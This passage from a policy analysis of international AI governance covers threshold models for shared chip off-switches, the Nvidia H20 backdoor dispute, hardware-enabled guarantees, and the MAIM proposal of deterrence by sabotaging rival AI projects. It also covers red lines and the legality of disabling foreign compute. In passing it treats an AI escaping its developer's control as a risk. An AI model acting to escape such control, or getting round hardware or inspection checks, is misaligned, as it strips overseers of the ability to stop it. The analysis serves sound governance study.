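A low threshold makes a wrongful shutdown more likely, and a high one makes it easier for a defector to escape. Suppose each of nine founders has a 2% chance per year of triggering the switch wrongly, because of hackers, bad intelligence or a domestic political fight. If any one can act, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is

1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 16.6% a year,

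or about one every six years. If it takes three, the chance falls to about 0.06%, even if their errors need only occur in the same year. It would be lower still if requests expired after a few days.

If one founder defects and each of the other eight independently has an even chance of acting against it, at least one acts in 99.6% of cases, at least three in 85.5%, and at least six in only 14.5%.

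The last two columns of the table show the results of using these chances in the earlier deterrence model, where an unanswered diversion is worth 100 and complying is worth 40.

| Keys needed | Wrongful shutdown in a year | Enough holders act against a defector | Value of defecting | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 99.6% | 19.3 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 21.8 | 39.2 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 85.5% | 30.7 | 40.0 |
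| 4 | 0.002% | 63.7% | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| 6 | About 1 in 200 million | 14.5% | 88.3 | 40.0 |

Deterrence holds if a shutdown requires up to three keys and fails if it requires four or more. Requiring two gives the widest margin, because it nearly eliminates wrongful shutdowns while leaving the response almost certain. The Multi-Sovereign strategy's 30% threshold would mean three of nine members. Forethought's rule for decrypting weights and making major decisions requires six of nine, and if the same rule applied to the off-switches, a defector would usually escape shutdown.

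In a larger group, the chance of a response depends more on how willing members are on average. With 30 members and a threshold of nine, the chance rises to 98.8% if each of the other 29 has an even chance of acting. But if each has only a one-in-five chance, it falls to 11%, compared with 20% for a group of nine with a threshold of three. Adding reluctant members therefore weakens the threat even if the threshold stays at about 30% of the membership.

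### Why real votes are not independent

The calculation treats each government's decision as independent, but governments would see much of the same evidence and face the same pressure. Four of the eight founders that would have to judge the United States are its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement. They might depend on American intelligence to learn that the United States had defected.

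Suppose the evidence is convincing half the time. Each of the eight governments has a 90% chance of acting when it is convincing and a 10% chance when it isn't, so each still has a 50% chance overall. But the chance that at least three act falls from 85.5% to 52%, and deterrence fails. The chance that at least six act rises from 14.5% to 48%. When governments respond to the same evidence, changing the threshold matters much less than improving that evidence.

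Shared mistakes also weaken the protection against wrongful shutdowns. If there is a 1% chance each year of a forged report that has a 50% chance of persuading each of the nine keyholders, the risk of a wrongful shutdown under three-key control rises by about 0.9 percentage points, roughly 15 times the original risk.

Fear of retaliation can also keep the switch from being used. A small ally may want it used but prefer that others do it, and if all eight wait for someone else, nobody acts. Simultaneous secret votes would make this waiting less likely, though the target could still retaliate against the whole group.

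### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to a suspected off-switch suggests how it might respond to a real one. In July 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had lifted a restriction on H20 sales to China.

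Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit, and he distinguished them from optional software that the user controls.

Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, fits that distinction less well now that the company has decided to require foreign neoclouds to use it. The software still can't disable a chip, so Nvidia has not broken its commitment on off-switches. But a buyer who has seen a voluntary feature become compulsory may doubt that Nvidia would resist a US government order to add one.

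The summons is evidence that Chinese officials suspected a backdoor, but not that one existed. Beijing also stood to gain from that suspicion. CSIS reports that the Chinese government had already used American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads. Either sincere fear or industrial policy would have led to the same summons, so the episode can't show which mattered more, or whether a more trustworthy design would have satisfied the regulator.

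### Dependence on Washington and the pull toward domestic chips

Friendly buyers may object as well. CSIS compares AI chips with the American F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying. Their reasons included concern about American control through the aircraft's software, but also rising costs and a wish for autonomy, so the case is only partial evidence that buyers would object to off-switches.

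Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political rather than technical. A few chip-producing states, led by the United States, would control infrastructure that all other states need. Nuclear inspections offer little precedent for this, because the IAEA works with the consent of member states and can't shut down their reactors remotely. A state also can't remove a switch from chips it has already installed, as it could expel inspectors it had previously accepted.

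How much risk would a buyer tolerate? Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imported chip does work worth 100 a year and a domestic one does work worth 60. A politically motivated shutdown loses the year's work and costs another 200, because banks and hospitals stop. If the yearly chance of a shutdown is *s*, the imported chip is worth

100(1 − *s*) − 200*s* = 100 − 300*s*.

The buyer should choose the domestic chip once *s* exceeds about 13%. If domestic chips improve to 80, that threshold falls to 7%. A buyer that uses the chips only for research, and would lose only the year's work, would tolerate a risk of 40% before that improvement and 20% after it. Ministries and armies are therefore likely to switch to domestic chips first.

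CSIS forecasts that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel will benefit if buyers come to see American chips as tools of American policy. China is the clearest case of a state trying to replace American chips with its own. Ansari reports that assessments of its progress conflict: some place its manufacturing generations behind, while others describe chips close to recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation.

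The original Intelsat lost its position in a similar way. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. The United States also lost its Cold War motive for supporting Intelsat, which was privatized in 2001. Like Intelsat, the proposed AGI project would start with an interim treaty, which members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Members that had developed their own chips by then could bargain for a weaker off-switch or leave.

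### Would shared keys reassure buyers?

If several countries shared the keys to an off-switch, Washington could not shut down a buyer's chips on its own. That would reassure the buyer only if the other key holders were unlikely to follow Washington's lead. A Gulf or Southeast Asian state might expect nine American allies to use their keys as Washington wished.

If three rival blocs each hold a key to the off-switch and any two can use it, two of them can combine to shut down the third's chips. Requiring all three to agree prevents this, but it also lets a bloc that breaks the agreement veto its own punishment. No threshold solves both problems, because a bloc that can block an unjustified shutdown can also block a justified one.

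Limiting what the holders of an off-switch can do may help more than adding holders. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish discretionary enforcement, in which some parties can shut down a particular user's chips more or less at will, from enforcement by a ruleset that binds every user equally and predictably. They also propose a fallback baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It might guarantee each member enough compute for essential services even during a dispute.

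Fixed rules are slow to adapt, however, and whoever writes them still has power over everyone else. Automatic rules may also offend states as much as a foreign official with a switch would. Ansari notes that supporters of these chips doubt that fully automatic compliance checks are feasible, partly because governments would see them as violating their sovereignty.

### Could an open design rule out backdoors?

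Even a well-shared key offers no protection if the manufacturer has hidden a second way to control the chip. Aarne and Petrie recommend building on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but a published design can still hide a flaw. Observers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to explain away.

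American and Chinese engineers could start such a review in the dialogue on AI that their governments agreed to in September 2026. They could begin with a test chip that controls nothing, so neither government would have to accept an off-switch before it trusted the design.

If two blocs cannot design a guarantee processor together, each could supply its own, and every message would pass through both. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could secretly use a backdoor to approve forbidden work. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. But the arrangement protects against secret approvals better than against secret sabotage, because either bloc could lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

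Buyers would also need to know that factories had followed the published design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95%. They also suggest assigning devices to customers at random, which addresses a buyer's fear that its own shipment contains something extra.

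A cautious military customer might still refuse. Petrie warns that his chips would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request licenses. The owner could worry that those numbers carry secrets out of a data center that otherwise has no outside connection.

### Access to compute as a reward

A state that distrusts an off-switch may still accept one in return for compute it could not otherwise get. Exporters already attach conditions to sales. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States issued in January 2025 and later rescinded, limited how much computing power each country could buy but let approved buyers obtain it more easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that verification built into chips could extend this bargain by bringing manufacturers more customers while giving governments oversight.

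Belfield proposes a more specific exchange. States that could not buy ordinary advanced chips might still get chips with limited networking, which are poorly suited to large training runs. The seller would then have less need for an off-switch, because a captured or diverted shipment would be less dangerous.

Forethought's plan would let members buy frontier chips. Non-members in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused the terms would lose access to AI-related trade. A government facing that choice might reasonably call the offer a threat, especially since the founders would decide who was in good standing. The Multi-Sovereign strategy's stated terms are more generous, with compute quotas that reflect population and need rather than existing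 wealth.

Rewards also allow better protection against abuse. In the nine-member example, four-key control fails to deter defection because defecting is worth 48.4 and complying only 40. If access to chips and profits raises the value of complying to 50, four-key control deters defection, so the members can require one more signature before anyone shuts down a partner's compute.

The reward for accepting an off-switch has to continue after the switch is in place. If a state accepts the chips and its quota then shrinks, it loses its main reason to comply, and it may already have started building a domestic replacement.

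China and the United States are the two most important states and also the hardest to reward. China could join Forethought's project only as an ordinary member, without access to the founders' switches, so it would submit to other states' control without gaining any over them. The United States already has the chips, so its partners can offer it mainly money, researchers and a secure supply of lithography machines. Forethought thinks American leaders would value these much more if they expected AGI soon and feared what excluded countries might do. But expecting AGI soon would also make them value sole control more.

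## Can rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage?

An off-switch needs the consent of the state that will hold the chips, and the United States and China have the least reason to give it. Either could still hack or bomb the other's data centers without consent. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues made that threat the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could devastate the other even after a surprise attack. A state under MAIM would not wait to retaliate, as it would under MAD, but would strike before its rival finished a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

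### The four premises

The argument for MAIM depends on four premises:

1. A rival's lead in AI threatens a state's survival, because the rival might use the AI to dominate others or might lose control of it.
2. States can observe one another's AI projects, through espionage if not through inspections.
3. States can disrupt those projects before they succeed.
4. Governments on both sides understand all this.

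If the premises hold, a state that bids for dominance should expect to lose its project first, and so has little reason to try.

Among the paths to dominance, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival six months behind would trail by the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace.

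Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", but they also tell governments how to maintain it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs description and recommendation. A commenter who apparently co-wrote the paper conceded in a reply that it could have been clearer. The commenter thinks that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today and that states should work to keep them that way. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a government could accept that its data centers are exposed and decide to protect them.

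### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most provocative:

1. Espionage against a project and its staff.
2. Covert sabotage that makes training go wrong or hardware fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

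A state would start with mild measures and escalate only if its rival continued. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down, and would show how far the attacker was willing to go.

Several measures are meant to keep escalation under control. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that neither side mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would improve their cyber capabilities to reduce the need for missiles, build data centers away from cities, and keep chips from smugglers who might supply less cautious groups. They would also agree not to fortify their data centers, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that both stayed vulnerable.

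Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. They hope states will accept such checks, and eventually joint off-switches, to escape the risk of sabotage. They intend MAIM to last only until states adopt these measures.

### Would a rival's lead threaten a nuclear power?

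Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. They thought China could probably steal an American model, and that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still retaliate against a more advanced rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could turn a small lead into a huge one. The disagreement therefore depends on how much this automation speeds up progress, which cannot be inferred from the gap in 2025.

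The political scientist James Fearon questions the premise even if the gap is large, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organization RAND. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. Fearon concludes that even an extraordinary arms industry would give a country little power to conquer or coerce North Korea.

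*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more alarming conclusion with a formal model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the upfront cost. If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize of only 122. With a 10% chance, it needs 9,100, so a reliable ability to retaliate makes attacking unattractive. The model assumes that the loser of an AI race has no such ability, and that if the leader loses control of its AI, everyone suffers. Waiting is then no longer safe.

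Fearon rejects the first of those assumptions. He argues that if nuclear arsenals survive the arrival of superintelligence, a state that falls behind can still retaliate, so its loss would be serious but not fatal. His argument does not apply to the other danger, an AI that escapes its developer's control.

Leaders may act before theorists agree. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" to mean the United States using an AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. Foreign governments might come to fear this even if it is unclear whether such an advantage is technically possible. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for stability than the facts. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate what its AI could do to a nervous rival, though he acknowledges that companies seeking investment have a strong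 incentive to exaggerate.

### Where to draw the red line

A red line is an act that a state says it will respond to. A nuclear launch is an obvious red line, but AI development has none as clear. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that AI's share of research grows gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built to write better software will also probably be better at AI research, even if no one intended it.

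The table compares four possible red lines. The assessments of visibility are rough judgments.

| Red line | How visible is it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Poorly, since it happens inside a company's computers | May leave little time to respond |
| A dangerous skill, such as expert-level virology | Only to someone who can test the model | Skills can improve after training ends |
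| A large underground data center | Fairly well during construction | The owner may only want protection from missiles |
| A large concentration of chips, or an advanced chip factory | Best of the four | Also restricts harmless uses of AI |

MIRI prefers the last of these because inspectors and satellites could monitor it and states would have more time to act. But it would make MAIM much more restrictive, since states would be stopping all advanced AI development, not only its final, dangerous stage.

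In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive. No rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it, and a national blackout is easier to recognize than an automated research program. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to clarify their red lines through continuing talks. Washington and Beijing could do this in their new dialogue on AI.

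### Can a rival tell what it is seeing?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, accepts much of the case for MAIM but thinks states will misjudge one another's progress. They can count a rival's chips and data centers more easily than they can detect its improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. An agency that watched only for huge clusters could have missed it.

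Development is also spread among many companies. Arnold counts at least a dozen US laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is poor while Chinese companies work closely with their government. Both countries could also spread false information to look less advanced.

Spying creates a further problem, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spy's country catch up. A government that discovers an agent in its leading laboratory cannot easily tell whether the agent came to monitor the project or to steal from it.

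Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM gives governments a standing reason to attack based on that information. Their stronger reply is that MAIM includes inspections, which would improve the information. MIRI finds this circular. A state needs a believable threat to obtain inspections, but it can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect. It could threaten something else, such as an unrelated industry, but most governments would treat that as blackmail.

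The threat of sabotage also depends on rivals having time to act. Arnold worries about a breakthrough that unfolds in days or even hours. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate rests on direct evidence.

### Acting too early or too late

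Suppose a government learns that a rival state's leading AI company has moved most of its chips from serving customers to internal work, and that the company's researchers have stopped publishing. AI systems may have taken over the company's research, or the company may be preparing a new product.

In this example with invented numbers, a decisive lead for the rival would do the government 1,000 units of harm. A missile strike would do it 300 units of harm through retaliation and the risk of a wider war, whether or not the alarm was justified. The government starts out 20% confident that the breakthrough is real. Each month it receives a report that is three times as likely if the breakthrough is real as if the work is routine. Meanwhile, the rival copies its work and spreads it out, so a strike becomes less likely to succeed.

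| New reports | Chance the breakthrough is real | Chance a strike stops it | Expected loss from striking | Expected loss from never striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% | 360 | 200 |
| 1 | 43% | 60% | 471 | 429 |
| 2 | 69% | 45% | 681 | 692 |
| 3 | 87% | 25% | 953 | 871 |

Striking doesn't look better until after the second new report, and then only slightly. Even then, there is a 31% chance that the government would be attacking a nuclear power over routine work and losing 300. If it waits for the third report, the project will probably be too hard to stop, and a strike that fails against a real breakthrough loses 1,300. If the breakthrough took three weeks instead of several months, it would be complete before the first new report arrived.

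The decision depends heavily on how large a loss leaders fear. If they agreed with Fearon and put the loss at 400, they would never strike, because even a 70% chance of preventing it would be worth only 280. If they put the loss at 10,000, they would strike on a 5% suspicion.

Covert sabotage is much easier to justify. If it means a loss of 20 for the government and has a 30% chance of stopping the breakthrough, it is worthwhile whenever the government's suspicion exceeds 7%. The government would therefore begin at once and would often sabotage ordinary work. A rival that discovered the tampering might expect missiles to follow. Arnold warns of the same spiral of mutual fear that Schelling described.

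A good inspection could help the government act early against a real threat and leave an innocent rival alone. Suppose an incriminating result is 20 times as likely if the breakthrough is real as if it is not, and a reassuring result is 20 times as likely if it is not real as if it is. An incriminating result would then raise the government's estimate of the probability that the breakthrough is real from 20% to 83%, while a reassuring one would lower it to about 1%.

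### Can sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than end it, because developers can restart a ruined training run from a saved copy that survives the attack. Attacks on hardware can also do limited damage. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

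In MIRI's experience of two war games, teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed down but didn't stop. Even physical attacks didn't halt development in any game that MIRI had seen by April 2025, though MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Sabotage might not change which country is ahead. If it makes a project 30% slower, six months of work takes about eight and a half months. If it slows both countries equally, a follower that was six months behind still has the same amount of work to do to catch up, and does it more slowly.

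Hendrycks and Khoja still consider a delay useful. It gives governments time to negotiate, and a state that fears sabotage might choose a less dangerous research method. A state determined to continue would have to spend money on protection instead of research. These benefits are real, but they only slow a race, and the name MAIM implies more than that.

#### Dispersed and hardened sites

A state could spread its training over many sites. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize that frontier development depends on a few enormous, heat-emitting data centers and on fragile supply chains. Both claims can be right, because destroying one cluster would interrupt the project using it, but the attacker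 would need to disable much of the country's AI industry to stop the developer from moving to other clusters.

Burying the data center would protect it better, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as at an ordinary site and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Expanding the site later would be very difficult. The rival could also sabotage the project during construction or recruit an insider.

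The commenter defending MAIM suggests that states could threaten any project to build a large underground data center. But the UAE is considering underground sites because Iran has attacked data centers in the Gulf, not because it seeks world dominance. A rule against fortification would leave such a country vulnerable to attack by enemies who had never accepted MAIM.

Mueller points out that defenders have to pay for protection in advance, and that it may achieve little if the attacker can choose a weaker target, such as the outside power supply or a few important researchers.

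#### Stolen weights

Theft can make sabotage less necessary, because China has less reason to fear falling behind if it can copy the leading American model. For this reason, the commenter even describes stealing weights as a way of maiming a rival's project. Theft also makes sabotage less effective, because an attacker who feared that the model might escape control would have to act in two countries.

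According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, deterrence by sabotage requires security good enough to keep models from terrorists but poor enough for rival states to see and sabotage AI projects. A company cannot easily build defenses that stop terrorists but admit states. If security improves greatly, the losing side may turn to cruder methods. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

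### Escalation between nuclear powers

A country may hesitate to sabotage a rival's project because the rival can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war. A missile strike on a data center would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

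This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's own example. If the vague American threat protects the power grid from cyberattacks, it should also discourage cyberattacks on a data center's power supply. It would do less to prevent quiet interference with a training run, because that would hardly justify nuclear retaliation.

Mueller likewise argues that the American AI industry is too large to cripple with a few small strikes, and that the US nuclear arsenal should discourage anything bigger. Smaller attacks might go unpunished, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible, but they would do less damage and so be less likely to stop a determined rival.

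Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to prevent these smaller attacks. A state that is behind in the race has less to lose from such an exchange, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to capture a queen. The leading state would have to threaten something beyond its rival's AI projects, which would raise the stakes for both.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. A developer can fear sabotage without knowing who is behind it. This answers one objection, but the would-be saboteur may still fear the victim's response. Relying on anonymous sabotage also conflicts with the purpose of the ladder, because an early attack can warn a rival to stop only if the rival knows it was attacked and by whom.

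Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared with American action against Iran's nuclear program. That case shows that a state may use force to stop a dangerous technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A closer precedent is China in the early 1960s, before its first nuclear test. The United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese program but did not attack.

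*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival powers threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. These threats would protect data centers, whereas threats under MAIM would keep them at risk. A government could try to do both by threatening its rival's data centers and promising massive retaliation for attacks on its own. If its rival did the same, each would doubt the other's threat to strike first.

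The country in the lead may also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash consider in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as to deny them to rivals. MAIM offers little protection against a leader that already believes its AI can disable the other side's weapons.

### Do governments already think this way?

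Hendrycks and Khoja expect American and Chinese analysts to recognize the stakes, and they note that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare cyberattacks. But preparing an attack is routine and does not commit a government to carrying it out. Most governments still regard training a large model as normal business and bombing a data center as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think this will change as the dangers become clearer, and they compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have seemed absurd in 1930.

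Little public sign of that change had appeared by 2026. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to use.

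American policy analysts have begun to discuss sabotage openly. Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, considered how the US should respond if China developed AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he preferred cyberattacks and other sabotage to bombing, which he called the most dangerous option. The headline makes his advice sound more aggressive than it was. His order of preference resembles the MAIM ladder, but his advice is not evidence of US government policy.

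### Protecting data centers instead

Two proposals from 2026 would make AI projects harder to attack rather than keep them vulnerable. One of them, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), calls for the United States to build an AI industry that could survive an attack and continue its work, so that a rival would gain little by attacking.

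Under Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would gather better intelligence, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and disperse and defend their data centers. They would prepare hospitals, power grids and other services for AI-assisted attacks by anyone. He fears that MAIM would instead create what he and two RAND colleagues earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

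Both camps claim to apply the lessons of the Cold War. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, which removed the reason to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the treaty that limited missile defenses. These lessons are compatible for nuclear weapons because the superpowers protected their missiles and left their cities exposed. Frontier data centers are harder to classify. A data center resembles a missile if its owner can use it to gain power over others, and a city if it mostly serves ordinary customers, but many data centers do both kinds of work.

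Resilience can also protect reckless projects in well-defended data centers as easily as responsible ones, a problem MAIM was designed to avoid. Mazarr thinks the risk is acceptable because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no moment at which one country suddenly dominates. He acknowledges that a single sharp threshold could again tempt states to attack.

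*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a world of mutual sabotage with three alternatives. Its ratings of the four scenarios are judgments by researchers who favor an international halt.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or other bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
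| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| An agreed ability to halt AI, followed by a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, threatening sabotage is safer than racing for dominance but just as likely to lead to war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers the standoff stable only while states can see one another's projects clearly and disrupt them effectively. They probably can for now, because frontier training uses many thousands of chips. *Against racing to AGI* also sees an advantage in rivals slowing each other down, but warns of military escalation. If training shifts to smaller or better-hidden clusters, states could lose the ability to stop dangerous projects and still attack harmless ones out of suspicion.

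## Is it lawful to disable or destroy compute on another state's territory?

Legality depends mainly on whether the host state has consented and whether the two states are at war. The method also matters, because refusing to renew a license breaks far fewer rules than hacking or bombing a data center. No international court has ruled on such acts against AI chips, so the table below applies general rules of international law.

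| Act | With the host's consent | Without consent, in peacetime | Between states at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a license expire | Lawful | Usually lawful, unless a treaty promises continued supply | Usually lawful |
| Hacking chips so that they stop but can restart | Lawful within the limits of the consent | Usually unlawful, except in response to an earlier breach | Lawful against a military target, disputed against a civilian one |
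| Destroying chips by force | Lawful within the limits of the consent, though advance consent is disputed | Unlawful, except in self-defense or with UN Security Council approval | Lawful only against a military target, and only if civilian harm is not excessive |

### What a host can agree to

An act does not wrong a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of that consent. A host that accepts a temporary shutdown after a missed inspection has therefore not agreed to have the chips destroyed, or to a shutdown over tariffs. This basic rule appears in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as evidence of customary law, which binds states generally.

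A sales contract can't replace the consent of the host state, where the chips are located. A cloud company may agree that its chips will stop working if it breaks the terms of sale, and an exporting government may make an off-switch a condition of the export license. The buyer would then have little ground to complain. But the host government would not have agreed to this, and its laws against computer sabotage may still apply. An exporter would be safer if it also had a written agreement from the host government.

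Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will lead states to accept inspections and joint off-switches, but consent obtained by threats may be invalid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one party obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. A state that signed to avoid a missile strike could later argue that it had never validly consented. A threat to withhold chips would not usually void a treaty.

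Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would consent to both the disabling and the destruction of compute. The agreement's executive council could remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could also take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes. Such actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state would publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

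Between members, these terms would probably make a cyber shutdown lawful. Military strikes are harder to authorize in advance, because the UN Charter prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can consent years ahead to force it later opposes. In 1960, Cyprus signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to preserve its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus denied that the treaty permitted force.

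### When the host leaves the treaty

A state can usually withdraw informal consent at any time. In 2005, the International Court of Justice held that Congo needed no particular formality to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory. A treaty can delay withdrawal by requiring notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and Scher and colleagues would require 12 months.

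During those 12 months, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The long notice period gives inspectors time to supervise this, but if the state stopped cooperating and nobody disabled the chips, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year at the speed assumed earlier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to hold a state to such terms, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to get nuclear weapons.

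The draft also says that a former member would remain subject to Protective Actions. A state that leaves a treaty is ordinarily free of future duties under it, but the treaty can make some of them last longer. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, and investors continued to bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016. An AI treaty could similarly require chips already delivered to keep their off-switches. A clause preserving a right to bomb a former member would be much more doubtful because of the UN Charter.

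Lawfulness also depends on the type of off-switch. A stop command sent after the host state has left is a new act on its territory, so the sender needs continuing consent or some other legal basis. Under offline licensing, the remaining members only have to stop signing licenses, and they would rarely have a duty to keep signing them for a state that had left.

### Expropriation and emergency powers

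International law allows a government to take over foreign-owned property on its territory under certain conditions. Investment treaties commonly require a public purpose, no discrimination, a fair procedure and prompt compensation at market value. Compensation for 100,000 H100s would be about $3.1 billion for the chips alone. A host government that met these conditions could lawfully seize a data center, even if the owner's government considered the seizure diversion.

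A host can also gain control without taking ownership. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host might requisition a site in an emergency, restrict access to it or suspend payments under a contract. If the contract provides for arbitration, the company can seek to enforce an award in more than 170 countries, though sovereign immunity may protect much of the host's property from seizure.

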